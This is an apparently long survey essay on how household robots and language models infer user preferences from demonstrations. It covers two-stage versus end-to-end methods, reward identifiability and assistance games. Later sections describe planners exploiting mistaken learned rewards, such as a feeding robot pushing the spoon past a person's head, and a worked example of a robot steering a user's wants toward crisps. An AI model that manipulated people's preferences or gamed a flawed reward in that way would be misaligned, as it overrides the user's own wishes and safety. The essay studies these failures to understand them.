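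Sentences describe fine physical detail least well. "She likes thin slices", for example, doesn't give a thickness. The benchmark includes 75 preferences about such details, among them slicing thickness and tap temperature, which Xu and colleagues call action-level. Their main experiments concentrate on option-level and sequence-level preferences instead, because they consider these a sharper test of putting preferences into language. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the preferences about these physical details.

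### The objection that a summary can't add information

The model computes its statement from the demonstrations, so the statement can't contain anything about the user that the demonstrations didn't. Information theory has a precise version of this, the *data-processing inequality*. If T is the user's true preference, then

I(T; Ŝ) ≤ I(T; C)

where I(T; C) (a different I from the instruction) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the demonstrations reveal about the preference. Processing the demonstrations can keep this number the same or reduce it, but never raise it. If the user washes grapes but not bananas, and the model writes "she washes fruit", the exception is gone and the planner will wash the banana. On this view a two-stage method is at best a detour.

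The inequality is correct, but it limits only what an ideal reader could extract, not how easily a real reader can extract it. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so writing "83 × 97" next to it adds no information, but it saves the reader a good deal of work. The same limit applies to end-to-end imitation, since it computes its plan from the same demonstrations.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) take up this puzzle for language model training in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Their data are comparisons, in which a person has picked the better of two summaries of the same text, rather than demonstrations, but the choice of methods is similar. A developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, or can first fit a reward model that scores whole summaries and then train the policy to score well. The second method usually works better, even though it seems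 wasteful.

They begin by proving that it shouldn't. The reward model r gives a score to each summary ξ, and the probability that people prefer ξ₁ to ξ₂ is

σ(r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

so a one-point lead in score means a 73 per cent chance of winning. The direct method uses the same formula but takes the score from the policy itself, as the log-probability of writing that summary:

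r_π(ξ) = Σ log π(a_h | s_h)

Here a_h is the token (roughly, a word) at position h, and s_h is the text before it. Suppose that both methods can represent exactly the same set of scores and that both find the best fit. The reward model's scores are then the log-probabilities of some policy π. The second stage (in the standard version, which also rewards variety) gives each summary a probability proportional to e^r(ξ). Since e raised to a log-probability is the probability itself, the second stage returns π, the same policy that the direct method would have found.

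They also prove a narrower result of the same kind for demonstrations, using SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer the demonstrator's text to its own. In a simple, linear version of SPIN, the contribution of the model's own samples averages out to zero, so the update is exactly that of ordinary imitation.

### Why the detour can help anyway

In practice, the two-stage method did better when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to write summaries. Both methods used the same starting model, human comparisons, training algorithm, settings and number of training steps. For the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

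A reward model could improve a policy that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons, so the comparisons contained useful information that the direct method hadn't extracted. Nearly tripling the training set with more machine-ranked texts barely helped, so additional training alone doesn't explain the gain.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The earlier apple example shows why scoring can be simpler than acting. Each action subtracts half a point, so going to the sink and going to the board have the same immediate reward, and only the totals for the whole plans differ. Including the 5 points for cutting up the apple, the plan with washing scores 3 and the plan without it scores 1. A policy has to get this comparison right in every situation it might meet, whereas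 the reward function only has to include the penalty for cutting dirty fruit, and the planner works out the totals when needed.

Predicting the preference first also leaves fewer policies to consider. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 squares with four possible directions each, so there are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible policies. If each of the grid's 64 blocks either gives a reward or doesn't, there are only about 2 × 10¹⁹ reward functions, and a learner that infers the reward first considers only policies that are optimal for one of them. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the two-stage method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly while considering only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. A direct method with that restriction would do equally well, but they know of no convenient way to impose it except by learning the reward first.

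Several experiments support the explanation. Reward models predicted held-out human choices better than policies used as scorers did, although both started from the same model and learned from the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

The more telling experiments are those where the two-stage method should lose its advantage. Two-word summaries require hardly any planning, so a policy should be about as easy to learn as a reward, and the method's gain fell to about 1 per cent. GPT-4o supplied the preferences in this test because no human ones existed, but that probably isn't why the gain shrank, since reward models had helped in an earlier test that also used GPT-4o's choices.

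In another test, they made the reward complicated. They scored each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary. Judging summaries by this measure in effect requires predicting the human summary, and a model that can predict it can simply write it out. The reward model did not improve the score, although there was room to improve, since further direct training still raised it a little.

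The advantage should also vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would show the right action in every situation. The evidence for this is weaker. The gap stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, and they conclude that closing it in summarisation would take far more comparisons than they had. They may be right, but the gap could also have stayed constant because the explanation is wrong.

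For a household robot, their account supports the two-stage method when the preference is short and the plan is long, as with "prepare the fruit before cleaning the counter" and a plan of 36 actions. The case is much weaker when the preference has to give a separate place for every object in the room, since it is then nearly as complicated as the plan. The theorems are about what a network learns from training examples, but Xu and colleagues only prompted most of their models, so the theorems don't guarantee that writing a sentence first will help those models.

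### Words, reuse and correction

Writing the preference as a sentence may help a prompted model in a different way, by connecting the demonstrations to what the model learned in training. If the demonstrations show the user washing an apple and a pear, a model that writes "fruit" can draw on what it has learned about fruit to infer that it should wash a kiwi too. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the extra information comes from the model's training and not from the demonstrations.

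Xu and colleagues tested how far such knowledge goes by asking models to name the preference from the instruction and the scene alone, without demonstrations. GPT-5.5 correctly named 82 per cent of option-level preferences this way, compared with 92 per cent when it had demonstrations. For sequence-level preferences, the figures were 19 and 78 per cent. Common sense is evidently a much better guide to where things go in a house than to the order in which a particular person does chores. It also doesn't help with questions on which sensible people differ, such as whether eggs belong in the fridge or the pantry. An end-to-end model has the same general knowledge in its weights, so the argument depends on the sentence stating the preference helping the model use that knowledge when the demonstrations alone don't.

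A preference written as a sentence can also be reused. "She washes fruit before cutting it" mentions no particular room, so a robot could store it and apply it next month without going back over the videos. The formulas don't quite describe this, since Ŝ is chosen again for each instruction and scene. A robot that stores its statements also needs a way to decide which ones apply to the current instruction and scene.

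The last advantage is that a person can read the statement before the machine acts on it. Even a reward function allows this when its features are familiar. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each, and published some of the weights their algorithm learned. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" driver and +0.234 for the "nasty" one, who tried to hit as many cars as possible, so a person could see from the weights which driver was dangerous before letting it drive.

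Weights can be misleading, though. One driver stayed off the road on the right except to hit other cars, spending 71 per cent of the time off the road and 29 per cent in the right lane. The learned weights were 0.056 for being off the road and 0.059 for the right lane, so someone reading only those two weights would think the driver slightly preferred the lane.

A user can check a preference more easily when the robot states it in a sentence. If the robot writes "the user goes to the sink before using the knife", she can answer "only for fruit, and not bananas". Her answer is evidence about what she wants that the demonstrations didn't contain, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit what it can add. She could also correct an end-to-end system, but she would discover the misunderstanding only after the robot had acted on it, for example by rinsing a loaf of bread before cutting it.

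Xu and colleagues argue that writing the preference down exposes a mistake before it leads to a bad plan. They didn't test whether users can correct the mistake, because their demonstrations come from a simulator and involved no users. Correction may work less well for the instinctive habits that make demonstrations useful, because a user who has never noticed her habit of washing fruit first may approve a slightly wrong description of it.

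## The case for leaving the preference implicit

The case for leaving preferences implicit is that a machine may be able to follow a preference without having a description of it, as people can. A user can wash her fruit for years without noticing the habit. A model that predicts well what many different users will do must already be using whatever distinguishes them, and writing the preference down adds a step that can go wrong.

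### What a good predictor has to infer

Suppose an engineer trains one model on demonstrations from thousands of households and includes each user's earlier sessions in its input. One user has washed an apple and a pear before cutting them, but not a loaf of bread. In the earlier calculation this history left three candidates: "washes fruit" with a probability of 0.764, "washes everything" with 0.013, and "no habit" with 0.223. Now she picks up a kiwi. The probability that she will wash it is

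0.764 × 0.95 + 0.013 × 0.95 + 0.223 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85

The usual loss in behavioural cloning, −log π(a | s), is lowest on average when the model gives exactly this probability. A model that reaches this minimum must therefore act as if it had weighed all three candidates, even if its weights contain nothing like a sentence about fruit. A model that ignored her history would give 0.68, the average over all users.

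The training signal for doing better is weak, though. For users with this history, moving from 0.68 to 0.85 lowers the average loss at that action by only about 0.08 nats, another instance of the dilution problem. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes that the theoretical argument applies in the limit of large data, and treats whether a finite network carries out the computation as a separate question.

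*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) tested the idea on simulated agents, each of which planned optimally for its own reward function. A network called ToMnet predicted what an agent would do in a new environment from records of that agent's past behaviour. Its predictions improved with more records. With none, it predicted what any agent would do, such as consuming the only object within reach. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes the network as having learned a compact internal code for types of agent that could reproduce inferences about goals and costs. But it argues that learning from data alone may not be enough, because other studies found that standard networks had trouble representing false beliefs. This limitation matters less for a robot that only needs to know where the fruit goes.

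For language models, the standard version of the argument comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has an underlying *concept*, such as the pattern of an encyclopaedia biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the next words well, and it can do the same with a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 rated "Polish" the most probable ending for "Marie Curie was". In symbols (with a sum where the paper has an integral):

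p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. If the concept is a user's preference and the output is her next action, this is the same calculation as in the kiwi example. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most probable answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, because the examples reduce the weight of every wrong concept relative to the right one.

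The proof assumes that the right concept belongs to the family of concepts the model was trained on, so it doesn't cover a habit unlike any in the training data. It also assumes that the examples distinguish the right concept from the others by enough to outweigh the confusion from stringing unrelated examples together in a prompt. For example, if a user only ever cuts fruit, her demonstrations don't show whether she washes only fruit or everything.

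To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with built-in concepts. The networks became more accurate when given more examples or longer ones. Removing the concept structure from the training text showed that this learning depended on it. The order of the examples also affected the networks' performance, and in some settings they did better with no examples than with a few.

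Later experiments with small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) are more impressive. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) tested a network on problems with a known exact Bayesian answer, and the gap between the network and that answer essentially vanished after three or four examples. *Universal priors* (2026) also found that a trained transformer came very close to the Bayesian estimator on problems like those in its training. However, *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a review of this work, mentions departures from the Bayesian rule outside the families of problems that the networks had trained on, and a user with an unusual preference, such as keeping her fruit on the bed, may well fall outside those families.

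### Language models that fail the Bayesian test

Large language models trained on ordinary text have a weaker record. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the *martingale property*, which any Bayesian learner has when the order of the examples doesn't matter:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

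A model can predict the next example directly from the examples in its prompt, or it can first make up some examples and then predict a later one. Averaged over everything the model might have made up, the second prediction should match the first, because invented examples add no information about the user.

The earlier example of washers and non-washers has this property. The model there gave an 86 per cent probability to washing the apple. If it imagines a wash, its prediction for the pear rises to 94.5 per cent, and if it imagines a skipped wash, its prediction falls to 34 per cent. The average is 0.86 × 0.945 + 0.14 × 0.34 ≈ 0.86, where it started. (A single unlucky run can still mislead the model, which is why passing this test doesn't protect it from treating its own actions as evidence.)

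The language models passed the test when they generated only a few examples, but their predictions drifted on longer runs. Their uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The models are several generations old, and a system can infer a preference usefully without following Bayes' rule exactly. Still, the theory gives no guarantee to a designer who relies on a prompted model to infer preferences without stating them. The theory better fits models trained on many users' histories, but Xu and colleagues obtained most of their end-to-end results without such training.

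### What a single label throws away

A two-stage method that passes on only the most probable preference discards the probability itself. Suppose a robot has to put away some leftovers. Before watching this user, it gives a probability of 0.7 to her wanting them in the fridge and 0.3 to her wanting them on the counter. A demonstration reflects her preference with a probability of 0.9, since she is sometimes distracted. In the one demonstration available, she leaves the food on the counter. Then

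P(counter | demonstration) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

and the probability of "fridge" is about 0.21. Wrongly leaving food out costs 10, because it spoils. Wrongly chilling it costs 1, because she has to warm it up. The expected cost of leaving the food out is 0.206 × 10 ≈ 2.06, and the expected cost of chilling it is 0.794 × 1 ≈ 0.79. So the robot should use the fridge, although "counter" is the more probable preference by almost four to one. If the prediction stage writes only "she keeps leftovers on the counter", the planner leaves them out.

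The robot should leave food out only when the probability of "counter" exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. A second demonstration of the same kind raises that probability to 0.97, so acting on the label is then correct. Discarding uncertainty therefore does the most harm when demonstrations are few or mistakes are serious.

End-to-end imitation doesn't solve this problem, however. An ideal predictor of the user's behaviour gives a probability of 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 0.74 to her leaving the food on the counter, so a robot that takes the most probable action leaves it there too. The predictor estimates what she is likely to do, but not how bad a mistake would be. Imitation does benefit from summing over candidates when all mistakes are equally bad, as in the earlier example of the bowl and the plates.

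Defenders of an explicit stage can reply that it may pass on the whole distribution. The planner would then choose the actions with the lowest average cost:

Â = arg min over A of Σ P(S | C, I, E) × cost(A, S, E)

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes an agent that keeps such a distribution while it books flights. The agent considers different sets of weights on features such as carrier and price, and updates the probability of each set after every request from the user, so it can later choose from flights she hasn't commented on. A household robot could write "probably the counter, about 80 per cent", which a person can still read and correct.

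I think it is fair to say that this reply works where the candidates form a manageable list.

No such list exists for free sentences, and a planner can't average over preferences that nobody has written down. A prediction stage may also output the wrong probabilities, and watching what the system does isn't enough to check them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) makes this clear by separating an assistant's best action from its beliefs about the user. With the costs above, a robot puts the leftovers in the fridge whether it gives "counter" a probability of 0.3 or 0.79.

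### Fitting the description or fitting the decision

A prediction stage can also fail because no statement available to it is quite true. Operations researchers have studied this problem in decisions such as how much stock to order. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways to choose a decision w whose cost c(w, z) depends on an uncertain quantity z, given n past observations of z:

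- *Estimate-then-optimize* finds the description θ that makes the observations most probable, then takes the decision w_θ that would be best if θ were true.
- *Integrated estimation-optimization* picks the θ whose decision w_θ would have cost least on the past observations.
- *Sample average approximation* skips the description and picks the w that would have cost least.

Estimate-then-optimize corresponds to a two-stage method, and sample average approximation comes closest to having no explicit preference. The integrated method still has a θ, but selects it for the decisions that result, so θ may describe the user poorly.

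Suppose a user put away ten items, leaving eight on the counter (bread and fruit) and chilling two (fish and milk). The prediction stage can choose only between "she leaves food out" and "she chills food", and the planner treats the chosen statement as true. Estimate-then-optimize selects "she leaves food out" because it fits eight items, and the two spoiled items result in a loss of 20. The integrated method selects "she chills food", which is false for eight items but results in a loss of only 8. A direct method that can treat each kind of food separately has zero loss.

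The ranking reverses when the family of descriptions includes the truth. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, with enough data, estimate-then-optimize in this case has the lowest *regret*, the extra expected cost compared with the best possible decision. The integrated method comes second and the direct method last, though the two can tie. The result covers the whole distribution of regret as well as its average. It rests on a classical theorem that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator has a lower variance than the one that picks the description that makes the data most probable. The other methods learn only from the costs of decisions and use the data less efficiently.

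If the model family excludes the truth, the direct method's regret still falls to zero as the data grows, but the regret of the other two methods approaches fixed levels. The level for the two-stage method, estimate-then-optimize, is at least as high as the integrated method's. Experiments on inventory ordering and investment portfolios agreed with the theory and showed similar trends in smaller samples.

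A family that contains the exact truth is rare in practice, as Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, point out. They therefore ask how wrong the family is compared with the random noise in the data, and rank the methods by regret:

| Error in the family, compared with noise | Estimate-then-optimize | Integrated | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | best | middle | worst |
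| Similar | least variance, most bias | middle on both | least bias, most variance |
| Large | worst | middle | best |

In the middle row, which method does better depends on the problem. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that integrated training does better when the model family is wrong, and that traditional fitting may do better when the family is nearly right.

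These results support implicit methods less strongly when there are few demonstrations. Three demonstrations are very noisy evidence, so the error in a crude statement such as "she washes fruit" may be smaller than the noise, and the two-stage method could still do better. With thousands of demonstrations from the same user, the noise shrinks and the statement's missing exception for bananas starts to matter. This is only an analogy, because the theorems assume large samples and smooth costs, and they apply to methods that fit a model to the data, which prompting doesn't do.

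### Preferences stored as vectors

A system can store a preference as a *vector* (a list of numbers that it learns in training) instead of a sentence. A vector could in principle record the exact slice thickness that a sentence leaves out. Designers also don't have to decide in advance which preferences people can have.

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for chatbot users. Their data are choices between two answers rather than demonstrations. A language model reads each past choice and produces a vector for the lasting preference behind it, without writing an explanation. The system compresses these vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a codebook that it learns during training and uses for all users. The resulting set of entries represents the user.

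One version, EpiPersona-A, combines these entries with the current conversation and writes a description of what the user probably wants. A separate language model then reads the description and predicts which of two new answers the user chose. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions, in per cent, on two datasets for users not seen in training. Random guessing would score 50.

| Dataset and judging model | No user information | Best text-based method | EpiPersona-A |
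|---|---|---|---|
| Prism, GPT-OSS-120B | 56.30 | 57.48 | 59.38 |
| Prism, Llama-3.3-70B | 55.90 | 58.40 | 59.15 |
| Arena, GPT-OSS-120B | 64.36 | 64.89 | 66.07 |
| Arena, Llama-3.3-70B | 64.18 | 64.39 | 65.01 |

EpiPersona-A leads in every comparison, but by only 0.6 to 1.9 points. The 95 per cent intervals are about ±1.3 points on Prism and ±4 on Arena, so they overlap. Its lead over the best alternative is larger, about 5 points, when the new conversation is unlike the user's earlier ones.

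The ablations suggest that the codebook matters more than letting the vector take any value. Without the codebook, accuracy on Prism fell to 57.56 per cent, practically the same as the 57.54 that Zhang and colleagues got from a written summary of the user's stable traits. The codebook for Prism has 256 entries, so each entry conveys at most 8 bits, about as much as one label from a list of 290 preferences. Varying its size from 32 to 512 entries made almost no difference. The gain seems to come from sorting users' choices into shared categories that nobody had to name, which doesn't show that vectors can hold information that words can't.

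EpiPersona-A also turns its vectors back into text before they are used, so it is a two-stage method with a readable statement in the middle. EpiPersona-B keeps the preference implicit for longer, scoring the answers directly from the vectors. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 60.23 per cent on Prism, higher than any of the text-based methods. On Arena it reached 59.57 per cent, below the 64 per cent that the large judging models achieved with no information about the user, though the difference in model size makes that comparison hard to interpret. Users also have no obvious way to correct a codebook entry they disagree with.

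### When a planner exploits a mistaken preference

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that learned rewards, like the actions discussed earlier, can be attached to the wrong cue. A planner can make the consequences worse.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot movements. They then gave two policies the same amount of training, one to maximise the learned reward and the other to maximise the true reward.

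| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons almost perfectly but still produced bad policies. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have favoured moving it closer to the mouth. These usually amounted to the same thing in the recorded movements, but the policy went beyond those movements and moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, sometimes past it. Poor optimisation did not cause this failure, since the learned reward gave this policy an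 average score of 277, compared with 124 for the policy that fed the person properly.

The same thing could happen with the apple. Suppose the learned reward gives 0.6 points for each action at the sink, because the user's good plans include time there. Every action also loses half a point, so each extra rinse gains 0.1. The reward ranks the user's plans correctly, since a plan with one wash scores higher than a plan with none. But a planner that searches for the highest total will keep rinsing the apple for as long as it is allowed. A behavioural cloner that had also linked good plans to the sink would more likely wash the apple about once, because that is what the user did.

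This is a real advantage of imitation, though Tien and colleagues don't measure it in these results. They compare the failing policies with policies trained on the true reward, not with imitators. Covariate shift can also take an imitator outside the demonstrated behaviour. The danger from an explicit preference depends on its form and on how strongly the planner optimizes it. A planner may rinse endlessly if its reward grows with every rinse, but it can fully satisfy "she washes fruit before cutting it" with one wash.

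## The case that demonstrations alone cannot settle the preference

Two-stage methods and end-to-end imitation both depend on behaviour to show what a person wants. A more sceptical view is that behaviour does not always settle what she prefers, even if we watch her for longer.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called *degeneracy*. The Gradient gives a trivial example, a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward every plan is equally good, so washing the apple and throwing it out of the window are both optimal.

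The remedy proposed in 2000 was to choose the reward function that puts the observed policy furthest ahead of the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward. But in the apple example, the plan with washing leads by 2 points if the penalty for cutting dirty fruit is 3, and by 29 points if the penalty is 30. The rule therefore selects the largest penalty the designer allows, although nothing the user did shows that she cares that much.

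Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much about the reward function remains undetermined even with unlimited data. If the user always acts optimally, her demonstrations fit every reward function that makes the same actions optimal, so they are consistent with any penalty above 1.

She reveals more if she sometimes slips. A common model of imperfect choice, *Boltzmann rationality*, gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose she chooses once between the plan with washing, worth 3 points, and the plan without it, worth 4 − P, where P is her penalty for dirt. If she washes the apple 95 per cent of the time, then

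β × (P − 1) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

and with β = 1 her penalty must be 3.94. Skalse and colleagues prove that when β is known, unlimited data from such a person leave only a few kinds of freedom in the reward. One is *potential shaping*, which adds points for reaching a state and takes them back on leaving it (with an adjustment for discounting). Another moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Rewards for situations she could never reach also stay open.

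Most of this ambiguity matters only when the kitchen changes. If the user never makes a mistake, penalties of 1.5 and 3 are both consistent with her washing the apple. But if the sink is two actions further away, washing loses 2 points instead of 1, and a robot with the smaller penalty will stop washing the apple.

Moving reward between the possible results of an action can have much stranger effects. Suppose that turning on the tap cleans the apple nine times in ten and splashes the counter once. The user's true reward is 1 for a clean apple and −1 for a splash, which averages 0.8. A reward of 0 for a clean apple and 8 for a splash also averages 0.8, so it predicts the same behaviour. In a new kitchen where the tap splashes half the time, the true reward averages 0 but the other averages 4, so a robot that learned the other reward will seek out the faulty tap.

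Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment. For any average value, some reward function that fits the old data will produce it. The theorem does not show that a learner would choose that function, and it requires rewards that depend on an action's results. Demonstrations from several different kitchens would also reduce the ambiguity.

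### Separating what she wants from how she chooses

The penalty of 3.94 depended on knowing β. The same 95 per cent would also result from a β of 2 and a penalty of 2.47, or from a β of −1 and a penalty of −1.94. In the last case, she enjoys cutting dirty fruit but nearly always picks the option she likes less.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call whatever turns a person's reward function R into her policy π a *planner* p, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all her biases, habits and lapses. An observer sees only π, and even perfect knowledge of π in every possible situation doesn't determine R, because for any reward function, a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π produces exactly the observed behaviour.

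Applied to a user who puts her fruit on the counter, their argument allows all of these accounts:

| Her planner | Her reward | What a robot does if it adopts that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Fruit on the counter is good (R) | Puts fruit on the counter |
| Anti-rational, always picks the worst option | Fruit on the counter is bad (−R) | Puts fruit anywhere else |
| Follows a fixed rule whatever the reward | Nothing matters (0) | Anything |
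| Greedy, takes the most rewarding next action | One point for each action she would in fact take | Copies her |

The anti-rational account works because two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Under the account in the last row, a two-stage method reduces to imitation, because the "preference" is only a list of what she does.

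Choosing the simplest account of the user doesn't identify her preference either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them out. Suppose the right account takes 10,000 bits. A program could run the right planner on the right reward to obtain her policy, store that policy as a fixed rule, and set the reward to zero. If those extra instructions take 100 bits, the zero-reward account needs at most 10,100 bits, and perhaps far fewer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more instructions, so the anti-rational account is about as simple as the right one.

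They also conjecture that the right account is more complex than the empty one, because it must specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. The comparison depends on the programming language. A contrived language could make the right account the shortest, though they argue that no reasonable one would.

Even if we rule out the implausible idea that a user wants the opposite of everything she does, several ordinary explanations can fit the same behavior. She may leave fruit on the counter because she likes it at room temperature, because she has always left it there, or because the fridge was full.

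| Why the fruit is on the counter | What she does once the fridge has room | What she would want from a robot then |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Leaves it on the counter | Leave it on the counter |
| Habit | Leaves it on the counter | Whatever keeps it fresh |
| Full fridge | Puts it in the fridge | Put it in the fridge |

If someone who leaves fruit out when the fridge is full also leaves it out when the fridge has room, lack of space wasn't the reason. Demonstrations in more situations can rule out explanations of this sort, but taste and habit predict the same behaviour in both cases. Watching her after she moves to a new flat, where habits could weaken and tastes should not, is a sensible test, but it relies on an assumption about habits that the demonstrations don't supply.

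Beliefs cause the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who bets confidently although the cards make it unlikely that he can beat her. Alice calls. She may want money and trust the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and trust his confidence. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals, depending on whether she believes she will win.

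### How much assumption is enough

The theorem rules out inferring preferences with no assumptions about people, but a household robot can make some. Suppose its designer assumes only that β lies between 0.5 and 2, which means the user tends to choose what she likes. Her penalty for dirty fruit then lies between 2.47 and 6.89. The robot still doesn't know exactly how much she cares, but it knows that washing is worth at least four actions to her, twice the number it takes in her own kitchen, and this is enough to settle most of the decisions it will face.

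Armstrong and Mindermann accept a reply of this kind. They write that their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a learner given minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward could infer the rest from enough data. People often agree about what someone wants. On Armstrong and Mindermann's account, they can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. A language model may have picked up some of these assumptions from text in which people explain themselves and one another, which is one reason to expect more from it than from a learner that sees only actions.

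A designer can also let the machine learn part of the planner. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah discusses learning people's biases instead of assuming them, and gives *hyperbolic discounting* as an example. Someone prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but on day 30 takes the one chocolate. A common formula divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. With k = 2 per day, the two chocolates are initially worth 0.032 and the one is worth 0.016, but on day 30 the one is worth 1 and the two are worth 0.67. A learner that allows for k can explain both choices without assuming that the person's taste for chocolate changed.

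A wrong assumption about why people act as they do can do more damage than admitting that the reason is unknown. Suppose a robot's model explains people's choices by taste and random error, but not by habit. The robot sees the user leave fruit on the counter on 20 days. Under the model, a user who didn't care where the fruit went would choose the counter half the time, so 20 days in a row would have a probability of about one in a million. The robot therefore becomes almost certain that she likes warm fruit, even though she has never thought about it. Xu and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem because its simulator generates each demonstration from a known preference.

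### Preferences that take shape during the choice

So far we have assumed that the user has a definite but hidden preference. Some psychological findings suggest that preferences are often *constructed*, meaning that people work them out only when they have to choose, so the way the choice is presented affects the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is hard to say what those people "really" thought the chocolate was worth. In other studies Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the order of the questions changed how people described their values, and some participants who heard an argument about a choice puzzle changed their minds about which answer was rational.

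A preference can vary without being constructed. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) describes a woman who wants technical vocabulary when studying for an exam and plain words in a medical emergency. She may be consistent, and a statement of her preference only needs to include the situation. People's choices may also vary because they are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) notes that methods that treat people as roughly optimal can fail in that case. Suppose a user tries her tomatoes on the counter on Monday, in the fridge on Tuesday, and on the counter from then on. Tuesday was an experiment, but a learner that treats it as an expression of taste will conclude that she sometimes prefers them cold.

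Constructed preferences are harder to deal with, because there may be no earlier fact for the demonstrations to reveal. They also make it possible for a machine to satisfy preferences by changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann work through this danger. Let V be what the user gets by her own standards if the robot leaves her alone. If the robot instead steers her towards some new want that is easy to satisfy, and gives a small probability ε to the new want being her true preference, it expects

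ε × (value by the new standard) + (1 − ε) × (value by the old standard)

Suppose an apple has a value V of 3 points. The robot could put crisps at the front of the cupboard until she asks for them. It assigns a probability of 0.05 to crisps being what she truly wants, in which case they score 30. Otherwise they score 2.5, by her old standards. The expected score for crisps is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2.5 ≈ 3.9, which is more than the apple's 3, so the robot prefers to change what she wants. If she isn't fully rational, the robot has a further reason to take over, since it could pursue her goals better than she does.

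Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose helping people by increasing their control over their surroundings, which they formalise as *empowerment*, instead of inferring a goal. For example, a robot could clear a fridge shelf and leave the fruit within reach so the user could put it where she liked. This avoids guessing her preference, but leaves her to wash and cut the apple herself.

### Learning while helping

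Another response is to infer the preference but never treat the inference as finished. In ordinary reward learning, the machine learns a reward function from data and then optimises it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, although the robot doesn't initially know what that reward is. Researchers now call this an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the approach to several papers, including Shah and colleagues (2020).

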